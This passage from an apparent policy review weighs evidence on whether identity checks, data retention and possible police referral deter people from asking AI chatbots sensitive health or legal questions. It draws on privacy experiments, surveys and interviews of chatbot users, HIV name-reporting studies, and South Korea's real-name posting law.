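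The promise of confidentiality had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the text was less striking than the surveillance reminder. Participants may also not have believed the promise. Karpa paid them through their phone numbers, and people in Kazakhstan must register SIM cards with an identity document. Anyone who thought about this would have realised that someone could trace their answers despite the promise.

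### When researchers checked browser histories

All of these experiments relied on questionnaire answers. *Is knowledge power?* (Stubenvoll and Binder, 2024) also used browser histories, which record the sites people visited. Its 500 participants were Austrian students, most of them women. The researchers taught some of them facts about data collection and others practical ways to protect their privacy. According to Festic and colleagues, neither kind of lesson had a significant effect on behaviour, and the students who learned the facts reported less of a chilling effect over time.

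This does not contradict the Swiss results, because teaching students what companies collect is different from warning them. Students who learn the facts may find that some of their fears were exaggerated. Schauer argues that vagueness deters people, so replacing it with facts could make them bolder. But the study is a reason to interpret the others cautiously, because it measured what people did and found no change, whereas the clearest effects in the other studies are in what people said.

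### A chatbot that promises to forget

Few experiments have tested anything like this on chatbots. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) comes closest. In it, 127 Americans talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation. It introduced itself to the rest as a companion that would remember everything and get to know them, and their second session showed their earlier conversation on the screen. One session covered hobbies and tastes and the other covered loneliness and broken relationships, with half the participants starting with each subject.

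When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable with the stranger (5.9 out of 7) than with the companion (5.2). When they had already talked about hobbies the day before, the difference in comfort was no longer significant, and they enjoyed the conversation about loneliness more with the companion. Many people with a sensitive question are in the first situation. For example, a woman who opens a chatbot to ask about bleeding has probably not had a casual conversation with it the day before.

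People's behaviour changed less than their feelings. They rated their own honesty about equally high with both chatbots. They wrote an average of 86 words about loneliness to the stranger and 73 to the companion, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. Some who talked to the companion described holding back in ways a word count wouldn't show. One kept replies about personal relationships vague, and another avoided names and other identifying details.

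Cox and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from memory and how much from the chatbot's manner. A chatbot that says it will become your companion may put people off even if it remembers nothing. They also made many comparisons, and the main one, between the two chatbots across both topics, showed no significant difference in comfort.

The experiment is still relevant to New York's limits on chatbot memory. An adult who skips the age check will get something like the experiment's "stranger" chatbot, which might be more comfortable than the full version for a first question about a painful subject. The two situations are also alike in storage, since the law doesn't restrict it and Cox and colleagues kept logs of both chatbots' conversations.

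### Telling a chatbot or telling a doctor

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with doctors and found that chatbots were at a disadvantage. Lucas and Gratch's finding that people feared disclosure less when they thought an interviewer was automated had suggested the opposite. The 2026 study asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The words were the same for everyone, but some people imagined a doctor in the room, some saw a chat with a doctor on a phone, and some saw a chat with a bot.

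People were most willing to disclose to the doctor in the room, with an average rating of 4.78, followed by 4.23 for the doctor on the phone and 3.85 for the chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in the room was medium-sized, at 0.59 standard deviations. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor on the phone was smaller and not statistically significant, but that comparison is flawed because many people in the phone group apparently didn't believe they were chatting with a doctor. Asked whether they had been chatting with a machine, the phone group leaned towards yes, at 5.12 out of 7, not far below the 5.92 in the chatbot group.

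Lucas and Gratch's participants had a real conversation, while Alsaad and colleagues' participants imagined one, which may explain part of the disagreement. The recipients also differed. Patients usually tell doctors their names, and they may be willing to give up anonymity because a doctor owes them confidentiality and can treat them. If so, people deciding whether to ask for help care about who will hold the record and what the holder might do with it, as well as whether their name is on it.

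Sensitivity by itself seems to make a modest difference to whether people would use a chatbot. In September 2025, Beets, Jansen and colleagues gave 1,388 Dutch adults scenarios about conditions such as anaemia or an eating disorder (*LLMs for health*, 2026). People were less inclined to use a chatbot for the more sensitive conditions, but their intentions depended mainly on personal characteristics and how they saw the benefits and risks. Those who worried more about risks, including leaks of private information, were less willing to use the chatbot or share information with it. The researchers did not assign those worries at random, so people who dislike chatbots may simply have given more negative answers throughout.

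In some of the scenarios, the user uploaded a photo of a psychologist's letter for a summary. Such letters normally carry the patient's name, so this comes close to identifying oneself to a chatbot. But Beets and colleagues included the upload to cover a range of uses, not to test the effect of attaching a name to a question.

### How far the results apply to identity checks

No published randomised trial appears to have varied whether chatbot users had to log in, give their real name, or accept that the provider might report them to the police. None appears to have varied how long a provider actually kept conversations either; Cox and colleagues varied only what users were told about this. The table compares the main experiments that come closest.

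| Experiment | What differed at random | What researchers measured | Duration | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festic and colleagues | News with or without dataveillance | Comfort, plus finding a link or answering a personal question | Six weeks | 827 Swiss internet users |
| Stoycheff's 2015 experiment | Reminder of NSA monitoring | Stated willingness to react to a post | One questionnaire | 255 US adults |
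| Karpa | Reminder of surveillance or promise of privacy | Refusal to answer | One questionnaire | 5,025 people in Kazakhstan |
| Stubenvoll and Binder | Lessons about privacy | Browser histories and self-reports | Repeated measurements | 500 Austrian students |
| Cox and colleagues | Forgetful or remembering chatbot | Comfort, honesty and length of replies | Two chats, a day apart | 127 US adults |
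| Alsaad and colleagues | Doctor or chatbot | Stated willingness to disclose | One imagined consultation | 373 adults recruited online |

The Swiss and Kazakh results are surprisingly close for such different countries. In each, a brief reminder of surveillance led to roughly three more refusals per hundred opportunities to search or answer. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) also describes the effects in this field as generally small.

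The effect of three in a hundred, however, came from a reminder. It didn't make anyone in these experiments easier to identify, and many already felt watched. A passport check would make people easier to identify and would also single them out, so linking AI use to identity could have a considerably larger effect.

It could also be smaller, because the participants, like casual readers of Wikipedia, had no particular need for the information. In a survey of 898 Swiss internet users, however, Daoust-Braun and colleagues found that the link between noticing dataveillance and holding back was just as strong among people who felt a stronger need to search, comment or disclose things online. But the survey asked about everyday needs, and it can't show causation.

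In experiments on data retention outside chatbots, Hermstrüwer and Dickert's *Sharing is Daring* (2017) found that people tended to leave their data in place when that was the default, even though deleting it cost them little. The paper also warns that prominent notices and consent options can produce chilling effects. A chatbot that keeps conversations unless users delete them might therefore keep most of them, and a conspicuous warning about this might put some people off asking.

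A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could recruit people who already have a medical or legal question and randomly offer them a chatbot that requires no account, an email address, or an identity document. They could then count how many people ask, judge how specific the questions are, and find out a week later whether those who didn't ask got help elsewhere. Some people would give up on the identity check because it is slow or because they don't have their passport to hand, so another group should face an equally tedious task that reveals nothing about them. Comparing these two groups would show the effect of being identified. Researchers could also test the effect of possible police referral by telling half the people in each group that the provider may report conversations to the police.

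An experiment would have to be large to detect a small deterrent effect. If 60% of people asked their question without an identity check and 57% asked with one, researchers would need about 4,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cox and colleagues had about 60 people per group, enough to reliably detect only drops of about 24 points or more.

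## Surveys and interviews: what chatbot users hold back

Until someone runs such an experiment, the most direct evidence about chatbots comes from asking users what they hold back. Many leave out details, and some decide not to ask certain questions at all. But many people also tell chatbots things they consider private.

### Who asks chatbots about their health

For *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), the health policy research organisation KFF surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. In the survey, 32% said they had asked an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, including 16% who had asked about mental health. Among uninsured adults, 30% had asked about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for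 Health*, a similar share (34%) used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons.

Privacy is one reason people ask chatbots about health. In KFF's survey, 36% of those who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Pew Research Center found that 18% of all adults, or just over half of those who used chatbots for health, did so to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. These users presumably wanted privacy from doctors, relatives and friends, since the company that runs the chatbot still receives their questions.

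In KFF's survey, 41% of those who used AI for health, or 13% of all American adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Most of the uploaders (65%), or about one adult in twelve, said they were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. When Pew Research Center asked people who used chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one, 29% said extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat, and 26% not too or not at all.

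KFF found that 58% of those who had asked a chatbot about mental health, and 42% of those who had asked about physical health, did not follow up with a professional. Some had probably got what they needed. But about one in five users gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason for turning to AI, and nearly as many said they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. In the decision rule, B is high for people like these, so an identity check would have to frighten them a good deal to stop them asking.

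### Why half of Americans stay away

In February 2026, 51% of US adults said they never used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 people, reports how these non-users answered when asked about five possible reasons.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
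| Don't trust the accuracy of the information | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 14% |

Taken at face value, the second row means that concern about personal information is a major reason why more than a quarter of all American adults avoid chatbots. The share who would start using them if they could do so anonymously may be smaller. People could choose several reasons, and 83% of non-users also said they weren't interested. It is easy to agree that privacy is a concern when someone reads it from a list. The wording also covers advertising, data leaks and the training of AI models, which can worry people who don't mind giving their names.

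Still, non-users outnumber the people who use chatbots for health, and the studies in the rest of this section cover only users, except for part of one study.

### Sensitive subjects, shared anyway

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave emails. On average, respondents doubted that their own chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, 27% their mental health and 13% a legal matter.

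The two findings don't conflict, though together they look like the privacy paradox. People regularly tell their doctors sensitive things. Someone who calls a conversation sensitive cares about who sees it, but can still decide that the answer is worth the risk. At least 29% of the respondents must have done both, since 82% and 47% add up to 129%.

The gap shows that many people were still willing to ask despite ordinary worry about privacy, at the level ChatGPT users felt in 2025. It doesn't show how many others held back, because the 53% who had never discussed their health with ChatGPT include people who were well, people who asked a doctor, and people who were afraid to type the question, and the survey data can't separate these groups. It also doesn't show what the 47% left out. Only about 15% of the respondents paid for ChatGPT. Most of the others had a free account and some had none,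 so few had tied their chats to a bank card. Their willingness to talk is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they had to show a passport first.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether anonymity matters to users. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was. The scenarios varied at random in seven details, including who received the chats, why, and whether anyone had anonymised them. Respondents disapproved of most scenarios, and the average rating was 38. Leaving the chats un-anonymised lowered the rating by 1.4 points, and leaving in personally identifying information lowered it by 2.0. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered it by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent first. Ratings did not differ detectably by whether the chats went to a hospital, an insurance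 company or a government agency.

These effects are tiny, and the last result is hard to reconcile with interviews in which people say a great deal about whom they fear. Boredom may explain some of it. Half the respondents finished the survey in under eighteen minutes, which left at most about half a minute for each scenario. The scenarios also concerned existing chats. Someone may feel that any sharing of her old conversations is wrong, with or without her name, and still think hard about whether her name is attached before she starts a new one.

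### Questions people decided not to ask

A 29-year-old woman in Tennessee, which bans abortion, gave the clearest account of holding back a question. She used Microsoft's Copilot to track her cycle and liked it. "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't," she told researchers, because she did not want to share that. In a screening questionnaire she had rated her concern about privacy at only 2 out of 10, so a survey of general attitudes would have put her among the people least likely to hold back.

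She was one of 18 people, mostly women, whom Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). The video interviews lasted an hour or more. All 18 people had asked a general-purpose chatbot about sexual or reproductive health. The researchers deliberately recruited half from states that ban abortion and half from states where it is legal.

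Fifteen of the 18 participants felt comfortable or neutral asking chatbots about reproductive health in general, but many would avoid asking about abortion. In the states with bans, six said they would avoid the subject, citing the legal risk, while two had asked or would ask. In the other states, four would avoid it and five would ask. Some of those four preferred a more reliable source. The sample is so small that the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and many of the answers were about what people would do rather than what they had done. Still, the reasons people gave fit deterrence well, since they feared asking about one subject in the places where it could lead to prosecution.

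One participant in Washington state described almost exactly the mistake Schauer had in mind. She said she might ask about abortion out of curiosity and later have a miscarriage, and someone reading her history might conclude that she had ended the pregnancy.

Other users asked sensitive questions anyway. A woman in Ohio, where abortion is legal, described her symptoms to a chatbot during an abortion at home and asked how much bleeding should worry her. A woman in Indiana, where abortion is banned, gave her location and asked for nearby clinics on behalf of a friend. Their need for a quick answer may have outweighed any fear.

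In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice. They ran an online survey in August and September 2026 and analysed the open-ended answers. The 73 respondents, 60 of them LGBTQ+, lived in 17 countries and considered 15 situations involving mental health, relationships, and sexual or gender health. On average, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The margin of error runs from 18.6 points less likely to half a point more likely, and the comparison group had only 13 people.

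Privacy alone can't explain that difference. Respondents also said that chatbots flatter their users, get facts wrong and have no experience of human life. Some disliked AI altogether. Only 12% of LGBTQ+ respondents had asked or would ask a chatbot for tips on a new sexual experience, and one of them objected out of disgust at the idea, without mentioning data.

The written answers are more useful than the percentages because they distinguish privacy from people one knows from privacy from the state. One respondent, who had not yet come out, asked a chatbot how sexual orientation might change after a gender transition, since asking a friend would have meant coming out. Another man said he wouldn't mention his gender or sexual orientation to a chatbot in case the government was using it to track transgender people. He called this "conspiracy stuff" but still tried not to leave a record. Hobbs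 and colleagues also list him among those who valued the privacy of chatbots and had nobody else to turn to. For him, that privacy covered people he knew but not the state. An identity check would damage privacy from the state and leave privacy from acquaintances mostly intact.

### Questions with the details taken out

Chatbot users more often leave out details than stay silent altogether. Of the 18 participants in Kaleva and colleagues' study, 15 had deliberately withheld information such as their name, age or facts about their health. Eleven of the 18 had disclosed personal details, so at least eight had done both.

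People who use chatbots for mental health support behave similarly. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for this purpose at least once a month. They kept the word "privacy" out of their advertisements to avoid attracting people unusually worried about it. Ten of the 21 protected themselves in some way, mostly by removing or disguising details. One woman would ask the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discuss her own troubles as if they were the character's. Another shared most of her thoughts once she had removed anything that identified her.

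These people said the precautions made them much more comfortable about opening up. Removing their names helped them ask more freely, and identity linkage threatens that protection. If the provider stores a woman's passport details with her conversation, calling herself a character in a novel does little to hide who she is. She might then say less, or decide that the disguise was never worth much.

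Vague questions also get worse answers. A participant in Texas told Kaleva and colleagues that she gave the chatbot general information and got general information in return. This may not matter for a question about diet, but whether a woman who is bleeding should go to hospital can depend on how many weeks pregnant she is and which drugs she has taken. A provider that counted questions would see no decline if she left out these details, even though she would lose much of the benefit of asking.

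### Another account, another chatbot

Some users still ask sensitive questions but try to keep them from being traced. In Kaleva and colleagues' study, the participant who took the most elaborate precautions was a 23-year-old in Virginia, where abortion is legal. To ask about period cramps, this person set up a separate account with nothing attached to it, opened a private browser window and used a VPN, which hides the user's IP address. They had a technical background and rated their privacy concern at 9 out of 10. The only two participants who thought every reproductive health topic was too sensitive for a chatbot also had technical backgrounds. This matches Kappeler and colleagues' finding that people who know more about tracking hold back more, and it means that the people who take the most care are not always those in the most danger.

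In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans over six months who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. All 18 gave a first interview, and some also kept diaries, joined focus groups or returned for a final interview. Several had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because they thought Anthropic protected their data better. Others used temporary chats or a service that didn't require an account.

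When people switch providers like this, a fall in sensitive questions at one company overstates how many went unasked. The switching also suggests that some users compare providers' privacy terms and act on them. Anthropic has since introduced identity checks, so people who chose Claude for its privacy may have reason to reconsider. If every large provider adopted similar checks, they would have fewer alternatives.

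### Carrying on regardless

Eleven of Kwesi and colleagues' 21 participants took no precautions. Some trusted the company. Five thought that protecting themselves was pointless because companies would get their data anyway, and five liked the idea that their experiences might help improve the technology. Seven said that relief now mattered more to them than harm later. (Some gave more than one reason.)

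An identity check would affect these people differently. Those who are resigned already assume that the company knows who they are, so p in the decision rule is already high and showing a passport would add little to it. Those who trust the company might trust it less after it asks for a face scan. Those in urgent need would probably complete the check but dislike it.

Vecchione and colleagues warn against taking continued use as a sign of trust. Their participants often knew the risks and carried on because the alternatives cost too much or felt worse. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate. Another reasoned that if companies were going to use her data anyway, she might as well benefit. If identity checks spread, people like these might keep asking at the same rate but feel more exposed each time. The checks would then have made them worse off even though usage figures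 showed no chilling effect.

### When someone you know can read the chats

In most of these studies, people worried about observers they had never seen. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who shared a chatbot account, where anyone logged in can normally open everyone's conversations. They surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared a paid account, usually to save money, and interviewed 36 account sharers, 20 of whom had also taken the survey. Of those surveyed, 92% shared with family, friends or colleagues.

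The rule that survey respondents mentioned most often was to respect one another's privacy, but 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted looking at other people's chats. One learned from them that her brother had gastroenteritis. A parent read what her child had written to the chatbot after a scolding and regretted reading it. Another person asked the chatbot to take sides after a quarrel, and their girlfriend read the question and confronted them.

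Users changed what they wrote because they expected others to look. One considered asking for a fortune reading but didn't, because it meant typing in a birth date. Another switched to more formal, polite language. People also deleted conversations afterwards, used temporary chats, or opened their own free accounts for private questions. A few wrote for their audience, such as one who polished her English in case colleagues read it. These changes fit Penney's conformity theory.

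The study is good evidence that people censor themselves with chatbots when someone they know can see the questions. It gives no figure for how many questions went unasked, and its sample was not representative because the researchers found participants through personal contacts, social media and university forums. Participants could also easily avoid being seen by opening a second account for free, which would not be possible if a provider allowed only one account per verified person.

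It is less clear how far the finding applies to a company that holds a user's name. Some participants were more comfortable sharing with strangers than with people close to them. One preferred sharing with a brother's work acquaintance to sharing with the brother. So when a question is merely embarrassing, people may be much less bothered by an unknown employee at a verification company than by a sister who has their password. The women in states with abortion bans, by contrast, feared strangers, namely prosecutors.

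### People and questions the studies miss

Studies of chatbot users leave out anyone too worried to use a chatbot at all. Suppose 100 people have a question about abortion. Privacy fears keep 30 of them off chatbots entirely, and 14 of the remaining 70 use chatbots but avoid this subject. A perfect survey of users would find that 20% held back, when the true figure is 44%. These numbers are invented, but the error is always an underestimate. Kaleva and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke only to users and recommend studying people who stay away. Hobbs and colleagues included a few people who had never used a chatbot, but not enough to estimate how many people avoid chatbots because of privacy concerns.

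Recruitment probably adds to the problem. Kaleva and colleagues sent 110 invitations to get 18 interviews. Some people never replied and others couldn't find a time, but people who agree to discuss their reproductive health with strangers on a video call are likely to be less guarded than those who ignore the invitation.

Other errors may exaggerate how much people hold back. An interviewer who spends half an hour on privacy may prompt people to remember precautions they rarely take, or to claim ones they think they ought to take. Kwesi and colleagues had no chat logs to check the answers against. People also tend to sound more reticent when asked about their feelings than when asked what they have done. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 US chatbot users, recruited through social media and friends, and 70% said they were hesitant to share medical information.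 In KFF's survey, by contrast, 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded some. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but many hesitant people evidently share it anyway.

Companies that sell VPNs, data-removal services and similar products also publish surveys about privacy and AI. These surveys deserve little weight here because the companies choose the questions and gain customers when people worry. In addition, respondents who say they "would stop" using a chatbot that asked for their name don't have to act on that answer.

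Perhaps the hardest problem is that many users don't know how companies handle their data, so their behaviour rests on beliefs that could change. Seventeen of Kwesi and colleagues' 21 participants had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their conversations. Seven wrongly believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected what they said about their mental health, and one assumed that she had agreed to something like a therapist's confidentiality terms when she signed up. Others overestimate the risk. A participant in Tennessee told Kaleva and colleagues that people in states with abortion bans should assume their questions go straight to the authorities, although OpenAI reports very few government requests relative to its number of users.

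Better information would therefore make some people more willing to ask for help and others less willing. The woman in Tennessee might feel freer to ask if she saw those figures. Someone who thought her chats had the same protection as therapy might stop asking after reading about Heppner, even if her provider never asked for her name.

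## Before and after names were required: HIV tests, websites and whistleblower lines

Chatbot companies have only recently begun checking who their users are, but other services made similar changes years ago. American clinics that tested for HIV began sending patients' names to state governments. South Korea made its largest websites verify the identity of everyone who posted a comment. Some of these changes took effect on a known date, so researchers could count how many people used the service before and after.

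### Three ways to take an HIV test

In the 1980s and 1990s, someone with HIV could lose a job, a home or health insurance if the wrong person found out. The danger depended partly on what the clinic did with the patient's name. Fleming, Ward and colleagues distinguish two kinds of testing in *Guidelines for National Human Immunodeficiency Virus Case Surveillance*, a 1999 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anonymous testing never links the result to the patient's name, while confidential testing records the result under the patient's name but keeps it private.

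Under name reporting, state law requires clinics that do confidential testing to send the health department the name of anyone who tests positive. By November 1999, 34 states did this, and four others collected a code instead. Health departments wanted the reports to track the epidemic, plan treatment services and reach the partners of infected people.

These arrangements have rough counterparts in chatbots. Asking a question without an account is like testing anonymously, and asking with a verified account is like testing confidentially. Reporting users to the police, as a provider might, is somewhat like name reporting, except that a health department offers treatment and the police can make an arrest.

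### North Carolina restricts anonymous tests

On 1 September 1991, North Carolina restricted anonymous HIV testing to 18 of its 100 counties. Irva Hertz-Picciotto and colleagues (1996) compared the four months before the change with the 16 months after it. Testing rose by 64% in the 18 counties that kept anonymous tests and by 44% in the 82 that lost them. The gap appeared in every social group they examined and was widest among adolescents and among African Americans and other non-white people. If testing had grown as fast in those 82 counties as in the other 18, clinics there would have carried out about 14% more tests.

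The restriction may not have caused the whole gap. Two months after it began, the basketball star Magic Johnson announced that he had HIV, which prompted many Americans to get tested. If the news had more effect in the 18 counties, testing would have grown faster there even without the restriction. Hertz-Picciotto and colleagues acknowledge that differences in awareness of AIDS, or people taking repeat tests, could have affected their result. Some people may also have driven to a county that still offered anonymous tests, which would widen the gap without reducing the number of people tested. But the gap was widest among adolescents, who find it harder than adults to travel to another county.

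Testing rose by 44% in the 82 counties, so without the comparison between counties, readers might have concluded that losing anonymity deterred nobody.

### Six states start reporting names

CDC researchers led by Allyn Nakashima reached a more reassuring conclusion in 1998. They counted HIV tests at publicly funded sites in six states for the 12 months before and after each state introduced name reporting. The table shows how the number of tests changed.

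| State | All tests | Men who have sex with men | People who inject drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | −10.5% | −4.3% | −15.0% |
| Michigan | −2.0% | +5.3% | −34.3% |
| Nebraska | +15.8% | +19.6% | +1.7% |
| Nevada | +48.4% | +12.5% | +18.9% |
| New Jersey | +21.3% | +22.4% | −0.6% |
| Tennessee | +62.8% | −4.1% | +16.6% |

Testing rose in four states, and the declines in Louisiana and Michigan were no larger than expected from earlier trends. According to California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS*, the researchers called the impact of name reporting "small".

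But testing among people who inject drugs lagged behind the total in all six states, as one would expect if people who break the law are especially afraid of appearing on a government list. Testing among men who have sex with men lagged in only two states, Nevada and Tennessee.

But the totals are an unreliable measure. Tests of heterosexuals at risk rose by 463% in New Jersey and 604% in Tennessee within a year. People's willingness to be tested is unlikely to have changed that fast, so clinics had probably changed whom they tested or how they classified patients. Such changes could hide a deterrent effect in the totals and could also make drug users appear to lag when their behaviour had not changed.

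The ACLU, a civil liberties group that criticised name reporting, objected that the study included no states without it for comparison. The group also cited South Carolina, where 51% fewer men who have sex with men took an HIV test after the state ended anonymous testing. That drop is much larger than anything in North Carolina, but the figure comes from an advocacy group's submission and also lacks a comparison group.

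### Why the HIV studies seem to disagree

North Carolina ended anonymous HIV testing in most of the state, but states that adopted name reporting usually kept it. According to *CDC recommends all states make anonymous HIV testing available*, the CDC required states to offer anonymous tests as a condition of funding unless state law prohibited them. Someone who feared being on the government's list could therefore still be tested anonymously.

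CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection* helps separate the two changes. In 1995 and 1996, interviewers in nine states recruited people at gay bars, at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases and on the street. They asked people how likely they would be to take an HIV test in the next year under different rules.

| Rule | Likely to take a test |
|---|---|
| Anonymous test, nothing reported | 84% |
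| No anonymous test, nothing reported | 72% |
| No anonymous test, code reported | 73% |
| No anonymous test, name reported | 61% |

Losing the anonymous option lowered the share by 12 percentage points, and reporting names to the state lowered it by another 11. Reporting a code made no real difference. People seem to have cared about being identified to the clinic as well as about what the clinic reported to the state.

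These answers probably exaggerate what people would do. The survey also covered 556 people who had never taken a test, and 19% of them said worry about name reporting was one reason, but only 2% said it was the main reason. Far more said their main reason was fear of finding out that they were infected (25%) or a belief that they were unlikely to have been exposed (18%). An identity check on a chatbot might similarly matter less than embarrassment, doubts about the answer or fear of bad news.

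Most people also didn't know the rules, which limited how many people the rules could deter. In the states that reported names, 60% said they did not know whether the health department received them, and only 19% correctly described their state's policy. Among untested men who have sex with men, 35% of those in states with name reporting gave it as a reason for not being tested, compared with 11% elsewhere, so the rule may have mattered more to a group that had paid attention to it. But few in either kind of state called it their main reason.

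New York's introduction of name reporting in June 2000 allowed a larger study. Rauscher (2008), in *Name-based HIV reporting doesn't deter testing*, describes the work of James Tesoriero and colleagues, most of whom worked for the state health department. They interviewed 761 people at high risk of HIV, examined testing records from three public programmes, and found that testing did not fall. About a quarter of the people interviewed knew that the state received names, 5.1% said worry about this had made them delay or avoid a test, and one person said it was the most important reason for doing so.

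New York had kept anonymous testing to offset any deterrent effect. If many people had been frightened, they should have moved to the anonymous sites, but anonymous testing declined. Staff attributed the decline to the growing number of other places to get tested. The records covered only about 22% of HIV tests in the state and left out private doctors, so some people may have changed their behaviour without appearing in the data.

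These results suggest that a chatbot provider would deter fewer people by requiring identity checks for certain features than by closing the service to everyone without a verified account. They also suggest that a visible identity check would have more effect than a legal change that few people notice. Patients in New York could take a test without learning about name reporting, but a chatbot user asked for a passport must either comply or stop. A new policy on police referral is more like New York's law, because most users will not know about it until someone they have heard of is arrested.

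### Who chooses to stay anonymous

Even if few people insist on anonymity, they may be the ones who most need the service. *Influence of anonymous HIV testing on national HIV surveillance* examines records from South Korea's 253 public health centres between 2000 and 2015. Anonymous tests were less than 3% of all tests until 2014 and 6.1% in 2015. About 69 in every 10,000 anonymous tests were positive in 2010, and 42 in 2015. Among people who suspected an infection and gave their names, the rate was about 20 in 10,000 in the earlier years of the study. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and one person could take several anonymous tests. Still, if a clinic lost only its anonymous patients, its number of visits would barely change, but it would miss a disproportionate share of infections.

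People who test anonymously may also do so sooner. California Healthline describes a second study from 1998, in which people who tested anonymously learned of their infection an average of 528 days earlier than those who gave their names. Anonymity may not have caused all of this difference. Fleming and colleagues point out that people who test confidentially often do so only once they are ill, because a doctor or hospital suggests it. People who seek out an anonymous test may be more alert to their risk.

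Collecting names also did not always lead patients to warn more of their partners, although officials expected health departments to help with those warnings. UCSF (1999), the University of California's San Francisco campus, reported that people who had tested anonymously and people whom clinics had reported by name both notified an average of four partners. However, *Hybrid STTR intervention for heterosexuals using anonymous HIV testing*, which describes a trial of anonymous tests, notes that these tests do not by themselves connect an infected person to treatment. Similarly, a chatbot that doesn't know who its user is can't by itself get an ambulance to someone who needs one.

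*No Place Like Home?* reports a survey in which 803 men in China who have sex with men chose between descriptions of HIV testing services. Removing the requirement to show an identity card increased a service's appeal about as much as removing a $7.50 fee. That is a modest sum for most people, but the choices were hypothetical, and the men most afraid of being identified may not have taken part.

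Later work suggests that the effect of name reporting depends on the setting. *Understanding attitudes, barriers and challenges in a small island nation*, a study from Barbados, cites research from several countries in which testing rates held steady after name reporting began, but cautions that Barbados could differ because confidentiality is hard to maintain in such a small society. *Stigma reduction in relation to HIV test uptake*, a review of research in poorer countries, links mandatory reporting to less testing in a few African countries. In some of them, including Uganda, laws against homosexuality made exposure especially dangerous. In the decision rule from the theory section, p is high in Barbados and C is high in Uganda. The American results may therefore be a poor guide to what a woman in a state that bans abortion would do.

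### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea introduced online identity checks in response to abuse. Around 2005, anonymous posters exposed the identities of several people and viciously attacked them. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, writes that a series of celebrity suicides blamed on malicious comments built support for a law. From July 2007, the country's biggest websites had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post.

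The Constitutional Court of Korea reviewed the rule in 2012 and described how it worked. The rule first covered portals and sites hosting user-generated content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, which raised the number of covered sites from 37 to 153. Most sites outsourced identity checks to credit rating agencies, which confirmed a person's name using details such as their resident registration number, mobile phone or credit card. Sites had to keep the identity records until six months after a post came down.

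Users could still post under a nickname, so other readers did not learn who they were. They could also read without identifying themselves. The rule therefore tested whether people hold back when a company and the authorities can identify them but the public can't. A chatbot user who has shown a passport to Persona is in a similar position.

*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) studied a leading portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, and a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. It compared posts before and after the rule took effect in July 2007 with posts from the same months of 2006.

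In the first three weeks, the average number of posts per day on the portal fell from 462 to 388, or 16%. The number of people posting each day fell only slightly, from 122 to 117, so most of the drop came from people posting less. But over the next six months, which included a presidential election campaign, the number of posts more than doubled. Cho, Kim and Acquisti concluded that participation depended more on political events than on the law.

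Their figures for individual users qualify that conclusion. Of the people who posted on the portal in the month before the rule, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% in the same period of 2006. On the newspaper's forum, where the rule changed nothing, the share who returned rose from 43% to 54%. People who had posted only once were the most likely to leave, while the most active users kept posting. Newcomers who joined for the election could have hidden the loss of these occasional users in the totals. If chatbots follow the same pattern, identity checks would deter people with one difficult question more than daily users.

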